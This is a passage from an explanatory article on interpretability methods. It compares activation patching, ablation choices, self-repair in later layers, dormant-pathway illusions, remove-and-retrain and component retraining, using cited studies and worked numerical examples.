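They also argue that a mean-field analysis of a wide network would have produced the trigonometric explanation of modular addition "for free", even if Nanda and colleagues had never found it. That would be a major benefit of the theory, but getting it requires solving the equations and recognising waves in the predicted weights. A researcher who only retrains neurons gets a set of weights and still has to interpret them.

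## How do activation patching and ablation differ in what they show?

Activation patching and ablation test what a component does while the network answers a question, whereas retraining the component shows what training would put in its place. Patching measures only the effect of how the component's activations differ between two chosen inputs, while ablation measures the effect of removing everything the component was contributing.

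### Patching in both directions

Heimersheim and Nanda call the input that produces the behaviour of interest the clean prompt, and the input that changes it the corrupted prompt. In the earlier example, the Eiffel Tower prompt is clean and the Colosseum prompt is corrupted. Researchers usually compare logits, the scores a language model gives to possible next words before converting them into probabilities. Suppose the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one. A researcher inserts one attention head's clean activation into the corrupted run, and the difference rises from −4 to 2. The patch has restored

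$$\frac{2-(-4)}{4-(-4)}=0.75$$

of the gap between the two prompts.

The researcher can also insert the head's corrupted activation into the clean run. If every component added its own fixed amount to the logits, this would destroy the same 75%. But components depend on one another, so the two directions can give very different results. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the two words together. The corrupted prompt contains random words. Corrupting the head breaks the clean run, but restoring the head doesn't repair the corrupted run, because "Peace" is still missing. If two heads supplied the same information, restoring either one would be enough to repair the corrupted run, and corrupting only one would not harm the clean run.

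A clean activation is therefore sufficient to restore the behaviour if it repairs a corrupted run, and necessary for the behaviour if replacing it with a corrupted activation breaks a clean run. Even a full repair doesn't show that the component produces the behaviour alone. In the Nobel circuit, restoring only the neuron brings back "Prize" because its clean activation already reflects what the head did earlier.

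The choice of prompts limits what patching can find. If one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel led and the other asks the same about Joe Biden, patching can find components that distinguish the two politicians, but it will miss components that establish that the answer is a country, since they behave the same way in both runs. If the measure is the difference between the logits of "Paris" and "Rome", a patch that merely damages the network may appear to restore "Paris" because it lowers the logit of "Rome" in the corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two logits separately. A positive result establishes a causal effect in this network, on these inputs, relative to this replacement.

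### What to put in a component's place

To ablate part of a network, the researcher has to choose a value to represent its absence. Suppose a neuron's activation is −1 on half the inputs and 2 on the other half, and the rest of the network squares it, so the output is 1 or 4. The table shows the average squared difference between the original output and the output after ablation.

| Ablation | Replacement | New output | Average squared error |
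|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 8.5 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.25 | 7.3 |
| Resample | −1 or 2 at random | 1 or 4 | 4.5 |
| Optimal | 1.58 | 2.5 | 2.25 |

All four methods remove all the information about the input that the neuron's activation carried, yet the largest error is almost four times the smallest. Li and Janson (2024), who proposed the last method in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain the difference by separating two effects. Deletion is the loss of information that later parts of the network needed. Spoofing is the harm done when the replacement makes later parts treat the input as a different one, or puts them in a state that no training input produced. Optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least harm, found by gradient descent. Any further error under the other methods comes from spoofing.

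Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They used indirect object identification, a task researchers often use as a test case, in which the model completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave milk to", where the right answer is "Mary". For the median attention head or feed-forward block, optimal ablation caused 11.1% of the damage caused by zero ablation, 33.0% of that caused by mean ablation and 17.7% of that caused by resampling. By this measure, most of the damage that the usual methods attribute to removing a typical component comes from the replacement.

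The choice of ablation method can also change whether a whole circuit appears sufficient. To test sufficiency, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. With circuits of 1,000 connections, Li and Janson found that optimal ablation brought the output closer to the full model's, with a loss 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. They acknowledge that optimal ablation can still spoof later layers if every possible constant conveys something about the input.

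Fitting the constant is a very limited form of retraining, in which the new component cannot respond to its input. The optimal constant therefore seems a better baseline for self-consistency tests, because only recovery beyond it shows that the retrained component uses its input. Suppose a researcher resets the neuron in the table and its output starts at zero. If the neuron learned to output 1.58 on every input, it would cut the error from 8.5 to 2.25, recovering 74% of the lost performance.

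### Later layers can compensate

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that removing an important component can damage the output less than expected from the loss of that component's own contribution. They tested a language model with 7 billion weights on 1,209 prompts that ask for facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output from other prompts, and measured the logit of the model's top answer.

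The study compared a layer's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the preferred answer's logit while every other layer stays as it was, with its total effect, which is the change in that logit after the layer is ablated and later layers can respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit, also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, ablating a layer that had added 2 to the logit would lower it by only 0.6.

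McGrath and colleagues found this in a model trained without dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of the network. Their result ruled out an earlier suggestion that dropout is the general cause.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports similar compensation for single attention heads on ordinary text, in several model families. For the same head, the compensation could be almost absent on one token and so strong on another that the model did better without the head.

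Part of the compensation needs no response from any other component. Before a transformer computes its logits, it rescales the sum of all its components' outputs to a standard size. Removing a head usually makes the sum smaller, so the rescaling enlarges what remains. Suppose the logit is 10, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes the rescaling 2% stronger. The logit changes by

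$$0.02\times10-1.02\times0.5=-0.31$$

instead of −0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling might explain about 30% of self-repair, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. They warn that other cases may also be side effects of putting a network into a state that no real input produces.

They also argue that ablation remains useful because a search for circuits only has to separate the components that matter from those that don't, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest. Those few would usually still stand out even after losing 70% of their measured effect. The argument doesn't cover borderline components or inputs where compensation is complete. Researchers can reduce the problem by freezing the rescaling, or by using path patching, which lets a patch affect only one chosen later component.

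More recent work suggests that layers partly undo one another even without intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured what each layer adds to a transformer's running total. In five of seven model families, a layer's contribution pointed partly opposite to the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated). The pattern was absent in GPT-2, the family that includes the standard test case for patching and ablation, so patching and ablation results from GPT-2 may not carry over to newer models.

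Patrawala and colleagues tested for a causal link by changing the size of one layer's contribution to the next layer's input. Doubling it made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing it made some layers, mostly early ones, write in the same direction as the missing contribution, though they caution that such a large change puts the model in an unnatural state. They also found that the next layer cancelled changes almost completely in some directions and amplified them by about half in others. A layer's direct effect can therefore include content that would soon disappear, while its total effect leaves out work that later layers take over.

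This also matters for retraining, because freezing the rest of the network fixes its weights but not its activations. If later layers restore 70% of the logit lost by resetting a component, retraining has only the remaining 30% to recover, and the component's training signal may be much weaker than it was originally. A retrained layer might also differ from the original in directions that the next layer cancels, so the difference would have little effect on the output.

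### Patches can open unused pathways

Researchers often patch a single direction in a component's activations instead of the whole component, because networks tend to represent a feature as a combination of many neurons. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can succeed along a direction the network doesn't normally use.

Their smallest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output. Its three hidden units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The third unit carries the input to the output. The first also holds the input but has no connection to the output, and the second is connected to the output but is always zero.

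Suppose a researcher patches the direction that combines the first two units equally, taking the activation for input 5 and inserting it into the run for input 1. The sum of the two units has to rise from 1 to 5, so the patch adds 2 to each. The hidden units change from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2\times2+1=5$. This matches the output for input 5, but the patch produced it by switching on the second unit, which is always off in normal use. Makelov and colleagues call this a dormant pathway.

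They found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, on the task with Mary and John. The model uses the order of the two names to find the answer, so they patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders and measured how far the correct name's lead over the wrong one fell. They focused on a feed-forward layer that earlier work had found to play no significant part. Patching the whole layer raised the lead by 8%, but patching a single direction in it, which they chose by searching for the largest effect, lowered the lead by 46.7%.

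The layer has 3,072 hidden activations but only 768 outputs, so at least three-quarters of the activation dimensions cannot affect the rest of the model. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of their direction that lay in those dimensions, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. The removed part had no effect alone, but it varied with the order of the names, so patching along the full direction also changed the part that could affect the output.

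The method can also succeed. Patching a direction in the running total between layers lowered the lead by 140.7%, enough to make the model prefer the wrong name on average, and still lowered it by 127.5% after the same kind of check. Makelov and colleagues therefore ask for evidence beyond a successful patch, such as the known role of the surrounding components.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed the search method, argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that these effects are facts about how networks represent information, and that the proposed check can reject a correct explanation. In the copying network, they applied the check to the third unit, which does carry the input. When they kept only the part of that direction that the output weights act on, the output was 1.8 instead of 5, and the effect was 20% of its full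 size.

Wu and colleagues' calculation depends on the length of the direction that remains. With this calculation, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, so it does better than the correct one. If the researcher instead rescales what remains to unit length, both directions produce the full output of 5. They state that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but in this network rescaling removes it. Neither calculation allows the check to identify the correct direction in this network.

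They also question the evidence from GPT-2 Small. The direction in the feed-forward layer changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything, since their own work on another model routinely reached about 85%. Makelov and colleagues argue in their original paper that several components usually share a task, so one component that consistently removes half of the correct answer's lead is significant even if it rarely changes the answer alone. The two groups disagree partly about how large an effect should count as success, which researchers can settle before an experiment.

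### Several explanations can pass the same tests

The copying network also shows why more tests of the same kind may not distinguish between two explanations. The third unit may carry the input, or the sum of the first two units may. Patching either from input 5 into input 1 gives an output of 5. Ablating either to zero gives an output of zero. For input 1, setting the sum to zero changes the hidden units from $(1,0,1)$ to $(0.5,-0.5,1)$. Makelov and colleagues note that the two directions swap roles if one rotates the axes used to describe the hidden units. They argue that this is less worrying in a real transformer, where such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

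Méloux and colleagues treat this as a general problem for causal tests. They cite an earlier study, also led by Méloux, in which exhaustive searches of toy networks found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour. They attribute such results to overdetermination, where several pathways are each sufficient to produce the behaviour. A researcher who finds one of these pathways may wrongly conclude that it is the explanation.

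Their remedy for overdetermination is to test the network further, usually with more targeted interventions. To test alternative hypotheses, they suggest controls such as an untrained network, a partly trained one, or the trained network with one block of weights randomised. A self-consistency test creates a similar control when it resets the component. If a patching experiment still finds the supposed mechanism in the reset component before any retraining, the result provides little evidence about what the original component had learned.

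Retraining would settle the choice in the copying network. Suppose the original training used a little weight decay. The first two units contribute nothing to the output, so if the researcher reset and retrained each of them, weight decay would shrink their weights to zero. The third unit would regain nearly its old strength, because without it the network outputs nothing. Patching the sum of the first two units would then have no effect. Retraining might not work as well in GPT-2, where an activation that is irrelevant to one task may be useful for many others, so retraining could restore it.

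### Removing something and retraining the rest

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a different solution to the problem of misleading replacements. They wanted to compare methods that rank an image's pixels by their importance to a classifier. Blanking out the top-ranked pixels lowers accuracy, but perhaps only because the classifier never trained on images with missing pixels.

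A procedure called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", blanks out the pixels that a ranking method rates most important in all the training and test images, then trains a new network on the result. If accuracy still falls, the pixels contained information that the new network could not get elsewhere. Several popular ranking methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

Retraining deals with the unfamiliar images, but it means that ROAR tests whether information can be replaced rather than whether a particular network used it. If photographs have the correct label stamped in two corners and a network uses only the left stamp, ablating that stamp would ruin the network's accuracy. A new network trained without the left stamp would learn to use the right one and do just as well. ROAR would therefore rate the left stamp as unimportant, although the original network depended on it completely.

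The same procedure works for components. Zhang and colleagues' 152-layer ResNet, for example, learned CIFAR-10 almost as well with most of its blocks removed. This result doesn't show whether the full network used those blocks, but resetting or ablating them in the trained network can help test that.

A self-consistency test freezes the parts of the network that ROAR (remove and retrain) would retrain. Retraining a component while those parts stay frozen may restore it, even if a new network could do without it.

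### Modular addition as a test case

Researchers have studied modular addition with almost every kind of evidence discussed here. Nanda and colleagues' ablations, described at the start, showed that their transformer uses its five key frequencies, but could not show why a particular neuron had one frequency rather than another.

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) answered that question for a two-layer network with 512 ReLU neurons that adds modulo 23. After training, each neuron's input and output weights formed waves of a single frequency. All 11 possible frequencies appeared, as mean-field theory predicts for a very wide network.

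One experiment is a kind of ablation that affects every neuron at once. The network was trained with ReLU, which was then replaced with another function without changing any weights. Accuracy stayed at 100% when the replacement was $|x|$ or $x^2$, but fell to about 4%, the level expected from guessing, when it was $x$ or $x^3$. ReLU is half of $x$ plus half of $|x|$, so the network must use the $|x|$ part. The $x$ part cancels out across neurons.

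Their formula for the network's output also shows how removing frequencies one at a time could mislead. Suppose the inputs are $a$ and $b$. If each frequency has equally many neurons with evenly spread phases, the neurons with frequency $w$ add to the score of each candidate answer $c$ in proportion to

$$\cos^2\!\Big(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big)\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

If one vote is the largest score that one frequency can give, then when $a$ and $b$ differ, the correct answer gets 5.25 votes from the 11 frequencies and the closest wrong answers get 2.375, a lead of 2.875. Removing every neuron of one frequency lowers that lead by at most 0.5, so the network still answers every question correctly. A researcher who removed one frequency at a time and checked only accuracy might conclude that the network needs none of them. Measuring the lead would show that the network uses them, and removing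 all of them would leave every answer with no votes.

He and colleagues traced each neuron's frequency to its starting weights. Random weights contain a little of every frequency. While the weights are small, neurons hardly affect one another, and the frequencies within a neuron grow side by side. A frequency grows faster when it is already larger and when its input and output waves are better aligned. The frequency with the best combination of starting size and alignment soon dominates the neuron. The researchers proved this for neurons that square their inputs and start with small weights. They compare the process to a lottery in which each frequency's starting size and alignment are its ticket.

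In a retraining test, the rest of the network has already learned the task, so the outcome might be different. A researcher could reset one neuron and retrain it many times from new random weights. If only the starting weights mattered, the original frequency should return in about one run in eleven. If it returned much more often, the frozen part of the network would be influencing which frequency the neuron learns. The researcher could also retrain the neuron from its original starting weights. If the frequency returned reliably from those weights and only rarely from others, the starting weights would explain the neuron's frequency even when the rest of the network is already trained.

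The background's influence might be weak. With 11 frequencies among 512 neurons, about 46 neurons share each frequency, so removing one neuron takes away only about 2% of that frequency's contribution. The trained network's loss was also about $10^{-8}$, so a new neuron would have almost nothing to learn from. Resetting all the neurons of one frequency together would leave more to learn. He and colleagues trained only whole networks, so their results do not show which of these outcomes would occur.

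### Two neurons that divide the tests

The linear network from earlier, whose output is $0.905x$, has 10,000 similar neurons. Ablating one of them would change the output by about $0.00009x$ on average, and patching it would have a similarly tiny effect. Both results are correct, since the network hardly depends on that neuron. But if a researcher reset the neuron and retrained it many times with the original noise and weight decay, its weights would follow the same distribution as those of the other neurons. That would support an explanation of the whole group, which ablating a single neuron could not do. Ablating all 10,000 together would show that the network depends on the group.

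Suppose one neuron out of 512 supplies 90% of the output, and it took on this role because its starting weights suited the task, as one random start in a thousand does. Ablating it would destroy most of the function, and patching it between inputs would move the output most of the way. Yet if the researcher reset and retrained it 20 times, the chance of at least one success would be about 2%, so the neuron would almost certainly fail the retraining test even though the network cannot work without it.

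Sampling near the neuron's trained weights would show that the solution is stable, but not how rarely training finds it. If the neuron were removed and the other 511 were trained from new random weights, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of them had a suitable start. So a new network might well learn the function without the neuron, even though it is irreplaceable in the trained network.

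The table compares the five kinds of test. The fourth column gives the conclusion that a positive result supports.

| Test | What changes | What stays fixed | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | One activation, copied from another input | All weights | If the output shifts, the inserted activation can cause that difference between these inputs | Whether the network normally uses that pathway; what happens on other inputs |
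| Ablation | One activation, replaced by a value with no information about the input | All weights | If performance falls, the output depends on the component's normal activation, relative to this replacement | How much of the fall comes from the replacement; how much later layers hide |
| Ablation with retraining | The weights of the rest of the network | The component's absence | If performance recovers, a network can learn the task without the component | Whether the original network used it |
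| Component retraining | The component's weights, after a reset | The background's weights and the training objective | If the original solution returns, training against this background can produce it again | Whether the network needs the component; what it computes; the false passes described earlier |
| Component sampling | The component's weights, usually near their trained values | The background's weights | If the loss stays low, many nearby settings work about equally well | Whether training would find any of them after a reset; whether distant solutions exist |
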